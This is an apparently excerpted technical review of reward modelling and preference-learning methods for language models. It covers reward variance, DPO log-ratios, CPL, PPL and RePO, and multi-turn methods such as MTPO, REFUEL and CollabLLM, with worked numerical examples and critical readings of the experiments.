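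Fu and colleagues also tried PAR on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B declined or collapsed when trained on raw scores, and PAR prevented this. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. Two of the researchers compared 200 replies from the PAR-trained Gemma2-2B with the starting model's replies, and preferred the trained model's 70.0% and 71.5% of the time. Its win rate on the same examples was 68.5% when GPT-5-nano judged them. The researchers' check supports the judge's estimate, but it doesn't compare PAR with raw scores.

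PAR's benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value function. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that PAR helps mainly by making scores easier for PPO's value function to predict. But GRPO also removes offsets and rescales the scores within each group, so it may already provide part of the same benefit. Fu and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of returns, but with their discount factor of 0.999 the bound is 1,000,000, which is too loose to explain much. They also acknowledge that PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best model saved during training. It mostly gave developers more time to stop training before the model got worse.

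If a developer added up these rewards over a conversation, PAR would favour longer conversations because its reward is always positive, and the log-sigmoid would favour shorter ones because it is always negative.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

Suppose the laptop assistant gives each of three replies a third of the time and almost never insults the user. Two reward models score the replies between −1 and 1.

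| Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the screen | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Check the charger | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Guess the battery | −0.4 | 0.90 |
| Insult the user | −1.0 | −1.00 |

Both models rank the replies in the same order and their scores span the same range, so they have the same accuracy on every pair. But nearly all of Model B's range is the gap between a reply that the assistant doesn't give and the replies that it does. Across the replies the assistant gives, the variance of the scores is about 0.33 for Model A and 0.0017 for Model B.

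For the question about the screen, the score minus the average is 0.7 under Model A and 0.05 under Model B, so the initial policy-gradient push towards it is 14 times weaker under Model B. The optimal policy also changes. With β = 0.05, it asks about the screen almost always under Model A but 67% of the time under Model B.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

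(variance of the scores under the starting policy, averaged over prompts)^(−1/3)

The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's score. Reducing the variance by a factor of eight doubles the bound. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every reply, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model succeeds in their construction because it gives one good reply a much higher score than every other reply.

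In their main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each reply's score with the average of the others sampled for the same prompt. A public reward model called ArmoRM stood in for the raters, so its score was the true reward by definition. The researchers fitted five reward models to its choices, varying how many comparisons came from the policy's own replies. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale.

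| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted half to the policy's replies | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted only to the dataset's replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the fitted models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Over longer training, the gains from fitted models levelled off earlier and could reverse as the policy exploited their errors. A score can therefore be the right quantity and still train the policy slowly, so rapid improvement is poor evidence that a score is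 a reward.

After one pass, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's replies. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement, and that more accurate models are usually harder to exploit.

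Putting reward models on a common scale can also make the prompt offset affect training again. Suppose scores for replies to a typical prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the offsets vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is then √10, or about 3.2. Dividing the scores by this shrinks the gaps between replies to about a third, whereas without the offsets the gaps would have stayed the same.

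### What accuracy benchmarks leave out

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred reply the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores within each pair. In the laptop example, the optimal action values of 5 and 3, the optimal advantages of 0 and −2, and PAR's probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50 all give the same accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't show that any of them is a reward. A model's probabilities contain more information. Model A predicts that raters prefer the question to the charger reply 67% of the time, and Model B predicts 51%, so enough repeated judgements would show which is closer to the actual rate. Those judgements still wouldn't distinguish reward from optimal advantage, for the reason given earlier.

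Perfect accuracy is enough for picking the best of several sampled replies, but in reinforcement learning the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, whose results on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench result, but its scores had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but not the best replies, because it was inaccurate.

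A correct ranking doesn't show which standard the reward model applied. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of two answers about mitochondria. The preferred answer is both more accurate and shorter, so choosing it doesn't show whether the reward model responds to accuracy or length. They trained simple classifiers on the reward models' internal representations to predict six qualities, including harmlessness and verbosity. For RM-Gemma-2B, the easier version of the test gave 90.9% accuracy on complexity but only 54.5% on harmlessness, which had two possible labels. Across reward models, the classifiers' results correlated strongly with how well PPO training turned out. An accurate classifier shows that the representation contains information about a quality, but the score may not use that information.

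Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, used labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, and found a trade-off between classification accuracy and the quality of generated replies. A model can gain accuracy by getting many weak preferences right while misclassifying some strong ones. The labels give information about the relative size of score gaps, even across prompts, but like the payments in Whitfill and Slocum's study, they don't determine the prompt offsets.

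### Smoothing scores across similar replies

A reward model computes its score from a long list of internal numbers, called a hidden state, which contains more information than the score. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, used hidden states to correct the scores of several replies to the same prompt. Their method, GraphAE, pulls the scores of similar replies towards each other while keeping them close to the original scores. The corrected scores are

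(I + λL)⁻¹ r

where r is the list of original scores, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. The matrix L records how similar the replies' hidden states are. Each diagonal entry is a reply's total similarity to the others, and each other entry is minus the similarity of one pair.

Suppose three replies score 4, 1 and 1. The first two have a similarity of 1 to each other, the third has a similarity of 0 to both, and λ is 1. The corrected scores are 3, 2 and 1. The second and third replies started with equal scores, but the second now ranks higher because it resembles a reply that scored well. GRPO's group advantages change from 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71 to 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding an offset to all three original scores adds the same offset to the corrected scores, and GRPO then removes it.

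Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a public Skywork reward model. For Qwen trained with GRPO, the correction raised the win rate from 51.5% to 57.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts for which GPT-4.1 judges the replies. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, another set of prompts, rose from 36.3% to 42.9%. The MT-Bench score barely changed, from 7.84 to 7.85. Results also improved with RLOO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works on whole replies.

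They tested whether the reward model's hidden states were responsible for the improvement. Measuring similarity by the scores gave results close to ordinary GRPO. Using the policy's hidden states helped moderately, and assigning the reward model's hidden states to the wrong replies gave worse results than no correction. These controls are good evidence that the reward model's representation contains useful information about preferences that is missing from its score.

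Another of their controls moved every score in a group towards the group average by the same proportion. This should have almost no effect in their formulation of GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes the shrinkage. The AlpacaEval results still ranged from 34.5% to 36.4% as the researchers varied the amount of shrinkage. This range roughly indicates how much results can differ for reasons unrelated to the transform, and GraphAE's gain for Qwen is well outside it.

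GraphAE reduced the spread of scores within each group, yet the policy improved faster, so advice to increase variance needs qualifying. Razin and colleagues' result concerns a reward model that assigns nearly the same score to the replies a policy is likely to give, whereas GraphAE removes score differences between replies that the reward model represents as similar. Spread that comes from noise doesn't help the policy learn. Li and colleagues found that the average score rose most in groups whose original scores varied most, and fell slightly in groups where they varied little. The correction also changed which reply scored higher in about 6% of the pairs they examined.

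## Language-model experiments that learn a policy directly from preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. A developer can still calculate the score that the trained model implies for any response by comparing the model's probability for that response with the reference policy's. For a single token, this score has the form of an optimal advantage.

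### A score hidden in the policy

For a given prompt, the KL-penalised optimum is

optimal probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Dividing by the reference probability, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β × ln(optimal probability of y / reference probability of y) = r(y) − β ln Z

The left-hand side is the log-ratio, which here always includes the factor β. It equals the score minus a term in Z, which depends only on the prompt.

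In the South African example, the two answers have scores of 2 and 1, equal reference probabilities and, with β = 1, optimal probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Their log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Each log-ratio equals the answer's score minus ln Z, which is 1.62. If both scores were 5 higher, ln Z would also be 5 higher, so the log-ratios would not change.

DPO uses this equation in reverse. It treats the log-ratio of whatever policy is being trained as the score, and puts it into the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

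loss = −ln logistic(log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response)

Z appears in both terms, so it cancels and DPO doesn't need to compute it. The policy starts equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are initially 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. With unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit it, DPO ends at the same policy as fitting a reward model and then solving the KL-penalised problem exactly.

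The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so both log-ratios can fall while the gap widens. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is common. The average log-ratio over responses from the reference policy equals −β × KL(reference, policy), which is 0 at the start of training and negative once the policies differ. Developers often train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, and the average log-ratio of those responses must then fall. A negative log-ratio therefore doesn't mean that a response is bad.

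### Splitting the log-ratio between tokens

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues showed that under the optimal policy each of these has a familiar form:

log-ratio of a token = reward + V(next state) − V(current state)

This is the original reward plus a change in potential, as in reward shaping. V is the optimal value under the KL penalty, and it equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q / β) over next tokens drawn from the reference policy, where Q is the value of adding each token.

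Suppose only three replies to the laptop complaint are possible: "Check the screen" with a score of 2, "Check the weather" with a score of 0, and "Replace the battery" with a score of 1. For simplicity, the last two words of each reply form one token. The reference policy is equally likely to start with "Check" or "Replace", and after "Check" it is equally likely to continue with "the screen" or "the weather". With β = 1, the value is 1.24 before the reply starts, 1.43 after "Check" and 1 after "Replace".

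| Token | Log-ratio | Ordinary optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Check" | 1.43 − 1.24 = 0.19 | 0 |
| "the screen" | 2 − 1.43 = 0.57 | 0 |
| "the weather" | 0 − 1.43 = −1.43 | −2 |
| "Replace" | 1 − 1.24 = −0.24 | −1 |
| "the battery" | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The log-ratios of the two tokens in "Check the screen" add up to 0.76, which is the reply's score minus 1.24. In the reply about the weather, "Check" still has a positive log-ratio because it could have led to the best reply, and "the weather" has a negative one. Dividing a judgment of a whole reply among its parts in this way is called credit assignment.

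Rafailov and colleagues also proved that log-ratios can reproduce the comparisons implied by any token-level reward, if both replies start from the same prompt and run to the end. The comparisons therefore don't show whether raters gave credit along the way or only for the finished reply. Neither the comparisons nor the proof settles the turn-level question of whether raters judged the finished reply by its immediate reward or by its optimal advantage in the conversation, because DPO works the same way in both cases.

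### A different zero

Log-ratios don't share the zero maximum of an ordinary optimal advantage. Their normalisation follows from the fact that the policy's probabilities add up to one:

average of exp(log-ratio / β) over the reference policy's next tokens = 1

For the first token in the example, this is 0.5 × 1.21 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 1. Wherever the policy differs from the reference, some tokens must have positive log-ratios and others negative. The two kinds of advantage become more alike as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios are 0.07 for "Check" and −0.86 for "Replace", close to the ordinary values of 0 and −1.

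Since the maximum is above zero, the theorem that exact advantages are safe to sum no longer applies directly. An agent that summed log-ratios with no KL penalty could gain by continuing to produce tokens with positive log-ratios. Keeping the penalty with the same β removes this problem, because the value of every state is then β times the logarithm of the average above. That average is 1, so every state has value zero.

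The normalisation also removes the prompt offset, which a separate reward model leaves free. But it does so by convention, so log-ratios are no better than other scores for comparing answers to different prompts.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether token log-ratios can be used to locate mistakes. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. Then, in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios distinguished the altered words and were similar elsewhere, although the training data contained only judgements of whole summaries. They call this demonstration qualitative. It used selected examples, so it doesn't show how often the method would find an error.

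They also used beam search, which extends several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable. For an optimal policy, this is equivalent to searching for a reply with a high KL-penalised total reward. Keeping five partial summaries instead of one raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, a sign that the search had begun to select replies whose implied score was mistakenly high.

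### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, built a similar method (CPL) on the assumption that raters judge segments by regret. Instead of a KL penalty, they use the randomness bonus introduced earlier, weighted by α. The optimal advantage of an action is then α × ln(optimal probability of the action), and the loss becomes

−ln logistic(sum of γᵗ α ln π over the preferred segment − the same sum over the rejected segment)

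where π is the probability the policy gives each action and t counts the steps. The method needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. With a finite set of actions, this kind of advantage is negative for every action unless the policy is certain of one. Two equally good actions, for instance, each have an advantage of −0.69 when α = 1. A later robotics paper, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), restates the model with a KL penalty.

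Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if raters judge by regret. They also proved that the fitted function is the optimal advantage for some reward function, with any amount of data. A network that outputs an unrestricted number for each action has no such guarantee, because of the offset. DPO is the special case of CPL in which each segment has one action and both segments start in the same state.

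With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions missing from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiplied the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that training favours policies that keep the probability of recorded actions high.

"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested its method, CPL, on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. The segments being compared were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A separately trained agent labeled the comparisons using its estimates of regret. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward function to the same comparisons and then applies reinforcement learning. When the policies received the simulator's state and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. With images as input, the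 two methods performed about equally on most tasks. CPL trained 1.6 times faster than P-IQL and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

CPL's lead over P-IQL suggests that CPL benefits from avoiding the difficulties of reinforcement learning, but it does not show how much assuming the wrong preference model hurts performance. Because the labels followed regret, the function P-IQL fitted as a reward was an approximate advantage. Knox and colleagues showed that exact advantages preserve the best policy when used as rewards, so P-IQL could also have succeeded in principle.

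Hejna and colleagues also used 100 or 500 human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL beat P-IQL on three of four datasets, but on the fourth it scored 48.3 to P-IQL's 71.6. They suggest that the single person who labelled that dataset followed rules planned in advance instead of judging by regret. They may be right, but they did not test whether regret predicted the person's choices better than partial return did.

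### Accounting for the policy that acted

Cho and colleagues replaced the optimal advantage in CPL with the policy-dependent regret defined earlier. Their method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), gives each action the score

α × [ln π(action) − expected sum of KL(behaviour policy, π) over later states]

where the behaviour policy is the one that produced the segment. For a preferred segment, training makes the recorded actions more likely and also pulls π towards the behaviour policy in later states. For a rejected segment, it does the opposite. Estimating the second term properly would require running the behaviour policy from every step, so Cho and colleagues use the rest of the recorded segment as a single sample. If the method looks zero steps ahead, it becomes CPL.

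The table averages their success rates over the same six tasks, with each segment in one comparison. Imitation means copying the preferred segments.

| Source of the segments | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies of similar skill | 55.4% | 68.7% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Policies of mixed skill | 44.0% | 57.8% | 40.4% | 66.2% |

PPL has the highest average in both rows, although P-IQL did better on three of the six tasks in each. CPL lost to P-IQL on every task in both rows and did worse on average than imitation, which is surprising because CPL had usually come first in its creators' own tests. Cho and colleagues generated their labels by a simpler procedure and say the labels may be noisier. Whatever the cause, the ranking of these methods changed between two papers that used the same benchmark and the same kind of label.

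When there is no record of the behaviour policy, PPL can be applied by treating each segment as if it came from a policy certain to take those actions. This reduced performance only slightly when the policies had similar skill, but much more when their skill was mixed.

### Regret-based Preference Optimization

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapted PPL to text. They argue that people judge partial reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), replaces PPL's randomness bonus with the KL penalty used for language models. The score of each token is

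α × [ln(π / reference) − expected sum of KL(behaviour policy, π) over later tokens]

and the loss compares the sums for the preferred and rejected replies. Without the second term, this is DPO with α in place of β. Kim and colleagues estimate the second term from the reply itself, as the average over the remaining tokens of ln(behaviour policy's probability / π).

RePO is DPO with more weight on later tokens and a constant added for each reply. Only π changes during training, so the other probabilities in the estimate contribute a fixed number to each reply's score. The rest of the score is a sum of ln π over the tokens, as in DPO, except that a token also counts in the average for every token before it. The weights in a three-token reply are therefore 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and the last token of a 100-token reply has about six times the weight of the first.

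The extra weight comes from summing policy-dependent regret over tokens. In the three-reply example, suppose there is no KL penalty and the policy that wrote "Check the weather" always completes "Check" that way. The best available reply is worth 2, both before and after "Check", while this one is worth 0. The policy-dependent regret is therefore 2 at each token, for a total of 4. The optimal advantages are 0 and −2, which give a total regret of 2. The policy-dependent sum is larger because it counts the mistake both at the token where it happens and at the token before. For "Replace the battery", where the mistake comes first, both methods give a regret of 1. The two definitions also agree when a whole reply is a single action, but at the token level RePO gives a mistake more weight the later it comes. Kim and colleagues give no evidence that people judge finished answers this way.

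The paper reports two sets of experiments. The first used about 16,000 prompts sampled from UltraFeedback. Four Qwen-series models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each replied to every prompt, and GPT-5-mini graded the replies from 1 to 5 on following instructions, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The reply with the highest average became the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected one. In the second set, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics wrote eight solutions to each problem from the training sets of GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). A correct solution was always preferred to an incorrect one. The paper gives the number of pairs as 69,000 in one place and 63,000 in another.

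The main competitors were DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO is based on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It uses replies individually labelled good or bad instead of pairs, and compares each reply's log-ratio with a common reference point based on the average KL divergence. The table gives results for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate is adjusted for length, and the MATH column shows the percentage of problems solved.

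| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 4B | MATH, 1.7B | MATH, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.90% | 23.4% | 44.5% | 53.44% | 56.66% |
| KTO | 34.73% | 30.4% | 63.9% | 54.42% | 67.38% |
| RePO | 36.61% | 27.1% | 60.1% | 54.50% | 65.54% |
| RePO without policy labels | 34.95% | 26.6% | 59.9% | 54.84% | 65.72% |

RePO clearly beat DPO on the conversational tests. On the 4B model, its adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 55.08%, compared with 32.89% for DPO. Results against KTO were mixed. RePO did better on AlpacaEval with the smaller model, but KTO did better on Arena-Hard with both models.

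The mathematics results are less reliable. Kim and colleagues tuned only RePO for these tests, and its learning rate was ten times that of the other methods. They report two scores for DPO on MATH with the 4B model, 56.66% in the main comparison and 63.70% in a later one, so RePO's lead is either 9 points or 2. When they sampled answers with five random seeds instead of always taking the likeliest token, KTO led on MATH by 54.0% to 52.6% with the 1.7B model and by 66.7% to 63.8% with the 4B model. On Minerva, a set of problems from outside the training data, RePO did better than KTO with the smaller model but worse with the larger one. The seeds varied only the sampling, so the reported uncertainty excludes differences between training runs.

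Recording the behaviour policy made little difference. The version without policy labels treats every reply as certain under the policy that wrote it, as PPL's fallback does, and its results are close to the full method's throughout the table. This fits the reading of RePO as reweighted DPO, since the two versions give tokens the same weights and differ only in the constant for each reply. It also fits Kim and colleagues' point that PPL used policy labels to avoid mistaking a weak policy for an unpredictable environment, a confusion that can't arise within a reply because adding a token to a text has only one possible result.

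The version without labels also worked on models from other families, though not in every test. It raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on MATH from 42.2% to 46.5%, but lowered its score on GSM8K from 82.0% to 80.4%, while KTO raised the GSM8K score to 84.6%.

### Unfinished solutions

Kim and colleagues claim that RePO has a built-in preference for finished solutions, which DPO must learn from data. To test this, they removed the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added up to about 30,000 pairs in which the full solution was preferred to the shortened one. With the 1.7B model, these pairs raised DPO's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's fell from 80.5% to 80.3%.

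The gain for DPO is measured from a baseline that differs, without explanation, from DPO's score in the main comparison. Ordinary DPO scored 77.3% there, on the same test with the same model, and the gain over that score would be 0.4 points. RePO's starting score is the same in both places.

The supporting proof, which is meant to show that the regret at the last token of a correct solution is never higher than the average regret at an earlier token, also has a sign error. Suppose the optimal policy wrote the solution and the reference policy was already certain of the last token. The regret at that token is then 0, but at an earlier token where the two policies differ, the average regret is −α × KL(optimal policy, reference), which is below 0. (Regret can be negative here because log-ratios can be positive.) The experimental finding about RePO's behaviour could still be correct, and the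 heavier weight on late tokens is a simpler explanation for it.

The experiment also provides some recent evidence on whether token log-ratios can serve as step-by-step scores. Training DPO on the extra pairs brought its token scores closer to RePO's. The mean squared difference fell from 0.073 to 0.056 for the 1.7B model and from 0.066 to 0.054 for the 4B model. But this measures agreement between two trained models, and RePO's scores are not known to be correct. Kim and colleagues also coloured each token by its log-ratio in two solutions to a baseball problem, one of which goes wrong at an early step and makes no further logical errors. Like the altered Reddit summary, this is an illustration. A proper test would use many solutions in which someone had marked the first wrong step, and count how often the log-ratios dropped at that step.

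### What the labels can test

No person supplied a preference in either set of experiments, so neither tests how people judge. GPT-5-mini was told to evaluate each text separately, so it did not make the comparison between a reply and its alternatives that is central to the regret account. Language models also judged the conversational tests. In mathematics, the label depended only on whether the final answer was right. A rater who judged finished solutions by reward would produce the same labels as one who judged them by optimal advantage.

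KTO's results are another reason not to treat a method's success as evidence for its account of how people form preferences. KTO starts from a different account than RePO, uses the labels differently, and performs about as well. Both methods could outperform DPO because of features unrelated to how raters form preferences. For example, RePO and DPO weight tokens differently, and RePO used a penalty strength of 1 while DPO used 0.1. Training DPO with RePO's token weights and penalty strength would show how much of RePO's gain remains without the reply-specific constants, which are the only other difference between the two losses.

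## Experiments on conversations of several turns

Suppose a user makes a vague request. If the assistant answers at once, the reward is 4 and the conversation ends. If it asks a clarifying question, the reward for that reply is 0, but the assistant then knows enough to give an answer with a reward of 7. Asking again about something the user has already explained wastes time and has a reward of −1. The best plan is to ask once and then answer.

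Raters who judge immediate reward give the answer 4 and the question 0. Raters who anticipate the rest of the conversation give the question 7 and the answer 4. Suppose both groups give the final answer 7, and a reward model learns exactly these scores. A developer can use either set of scores greedily, one reply at a time, or sum them over the conversation.

| | Greedy use | Summed use |
|---|---|---|
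| Raters judge immediate reward | Answers at once (4 against 0) and misses the question | Asks, then answers (0 + 7 = 7 against 4), which is correct |
| Raters anticipate what follows | Asks (7 against 4), then answers, which is correct | Asks (7 + 7 = 14 against 4), then keeps asking |

In the last cell, the 7 counts twice, once as credit for the question and once as the score of the answer. A pointless question scores −1 + 7 = 6, because the good answer can still follow it, so each pointless question raises the total by 6 while lowering the true return by 1. Double counting can also make the first choice wrong. If the clarifying question led to an answer worth only 3, asking would total 6 and beat an immediate answer worth 4.

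The problem comes from the level of the scores, as did the bias about ending tasks in the gridworlds. Comparisons between replies to the same message do not determine this level. Exact optimal advantages would be 0 for the useful question, −3 for the immediate answer, −1 for a pointless question and 0 for the final answer, and their sum would favour asking once. The correct result for summed immediate scores depends just as much on the level. If every score at the second turn were 4 lower, asking would total 3, so the assistant would answer at once.

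### Preferences between whole conversations

A developer can avoid adding up scores by asking raters which of two finished conversations is better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) argues that this is also easier for raters. A chatbot should usually answer a query directly, but when it lacks information, asking for more may be better. A rater can hardly tell whether the chatbot should answer or ask without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next. In the example, a rater prefers the immediate answer if they expect the assistant to misuse the user's reply and end with an answer worth 3. Marklund and Van Roy would attribute that choice to the rater's beliefs, not the rater's goals. A rater who sees the finished conversation doesn't have to predict how it will go.

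Lang and colleagues tested two ways of learning from such preferences. Multi-turn RLHF fits a Bradley-Terry score to the finished conversation and uses it as a single reward at the end. At each turn, a value network estimates the expected final reward. The second method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), extends the Nash approach described earlier. It scores a reply by the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to one from a competing policy, minus a KL penalty.

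The main test was a simulated lesson in which one language model played a teacher and another played a student. The student learned best through discussion, lectures or practical activities, but the teacher did not know which at the start, so finding out early could help it teach better later. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the conversations used to train both models and supplied the preference judgments.

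For comparison, the researchers trained teachers on labels for single replies. They collected these labels in two ways:

- A language model compared two replies to the same message and judged them by their likely effect on the whole conversation.
- The researchers simulated the rest of the conversation after each reply, and the label favoured the reply whose conversation turned out better.

With Gemini Ultra as the judge, multi-turn RLHF beat RLHF trained on the first kind of label in 54.8% of comparisons when the teacher had 770 million parameters, and in 82.0% when it had 3 billion. The best version of MTPO won 72.3% and 95.1%. The result depends on the opponent, though. With a smaller judge, multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF in 60.1% of comparisons, but it beat the teacher from before reinforcement learning in only 78.8%, while single-turn RLHF beat that teacher in 83.6%.

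The second kind of label did not help. With the smaller judge, RLHF on these labels won only 48.5% of comparisons against RLHF on the first kind. This result counts against the view that greedy training works well once the labels take the future into account. Lang and colleagues suggest that an estimate of what follows a reply becomes biased as training changes the policy. Policy-dependent regret also depends on the acting policy, which is how it differs from the optimal advantage.

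Luck may also have affected the outcome. Suppose the clarifying question leads to an answer worth 13 in 40% of conversations and to one worth 3 in the rest. The average is still 7, but a judge who always picks the better finished conversation will prefer the immediate answer, worth 4, 60% of the time. A score for the first reply, fitted to those labels, would favour answering at once. MTPO would too, because it maximises the chance of winning. Multi-turn RLHF can avoid the error, since its reward model scores each finished conversation and training averages over the outcomes.

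Preferences between whole conversations lost little information in a second simulated task, in which the model tried to sell a car for as much as possible. MTPO reached an average reward of 58.6 from preferences, and ordinary reinforcement learning reached 58.4 from the sale price itself. A program generated those preferences from the prices using the Bradley-Terry formula, so they fit that formula about as closely as preferences can. No people took part in either task, and in the lesson task the model that supplied the preferences also judged the main results.

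### The difference between two futures

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, used an existing reward model instead of collecting new preferences. Their method, REFUEL, generates a conversation between the current policy and a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then samples two replies and continues the conversation to the end after each. The reward model scores both finished conversations, and the difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two replies' action values under the current policy.

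Training fits the policy to that difference by minimising

( (1/η) × [ln(π(y) / π_old(y)) − ln(π(y′) / π_old(y′))] − [R − R′] )²

where y and y′ are the two replies, R and R′ are the final scores, π_old is the current policy and η sets how far each update can move it. If the question leads to a score of 7 and the immediate answer to 4, the target is 3. With η = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the new policy asks the question 95% of the time. In the version with luck, the differences are 9 and −1, and their average is still 3. Least squares recovers this average, whereas labels that record only the winner do not.

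The two final scores must be comparable even though the user's messages differ between the conversations, but training on comparisons of replies to identical histories does not guarantee this.

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama to simulate the user. They compared REFUEL with versions of REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same least-squares update. GPT-4 compared each trained model with the starting model on 500 test conversations. The table gives the average win rate over five turns.

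| Source of the earlier turns | Training on the last reply only | Training on replies at any turn, with their futures |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The policy's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Looking ahead added about 2.5 points in each row, and training on the policy's own conversations added about as much in each column. Both gains are modest relative to the sampling error, which is about 2 points at any single turn with 500 conversations. The pattern across turns is clearer. The model trained only on last replies from the dataset won 60.0% of comparisons at the first turn but 48.4% at the fifth, while REFUEL won 55.2% at the first and 58.6% at the fifth.

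In a second experiment, the researchers took the user's messages from existing dialogues, so nothing the assistant wrote could affect them, and a clarifying question would go unanswered. REFUEL still won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogues, against 80.2% for the version trained on the last reply of its own conversations. On UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. Multi-turn training can therefore improve a model for reasons other than gathering information, such as practice at continuing from its own earlier replies.

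### Scoring a reply by its simulated future

The closest experiment to greedy use of an anticipating score comes from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*. They score each reply by the average quality of the conversations that could follow it:

multiturn-aware reward = average of R*(conversation so far + reply + simulated future)

R* combines success at the user's task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, and the simulation usually stops after a set number of further turns to save computation. Every candidate reply follows the same conversation, so the conversation so far adds only a prompt offset to the scores. Training favours the higher-scoring reply at each turn. The score is an estimated action value, and the method does not sum it over turns.

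Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, but the code reflects choices the user never asked for, such as removing common words. The other reply asks about the user's requirements. A language model that rated immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A measure of immediate task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question, particularly when the simulation ran for two or three more turns.

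They also trained models on these different scores for a document-writing task. The models trained to look ahead produced documents closer to the target, had shorter conversations and were rated more interactive than models trained on any of three immediate scores. This is the relevant comparison with short-sighted training, but it covers only one task. The paper's headline gains, 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity, are measured against an untuned Llama model instructed to ask questions. These gains are relative, so in mathematics, for instance, a rise from 12.5% to 16.5% of problems solved is a gain of 32%.

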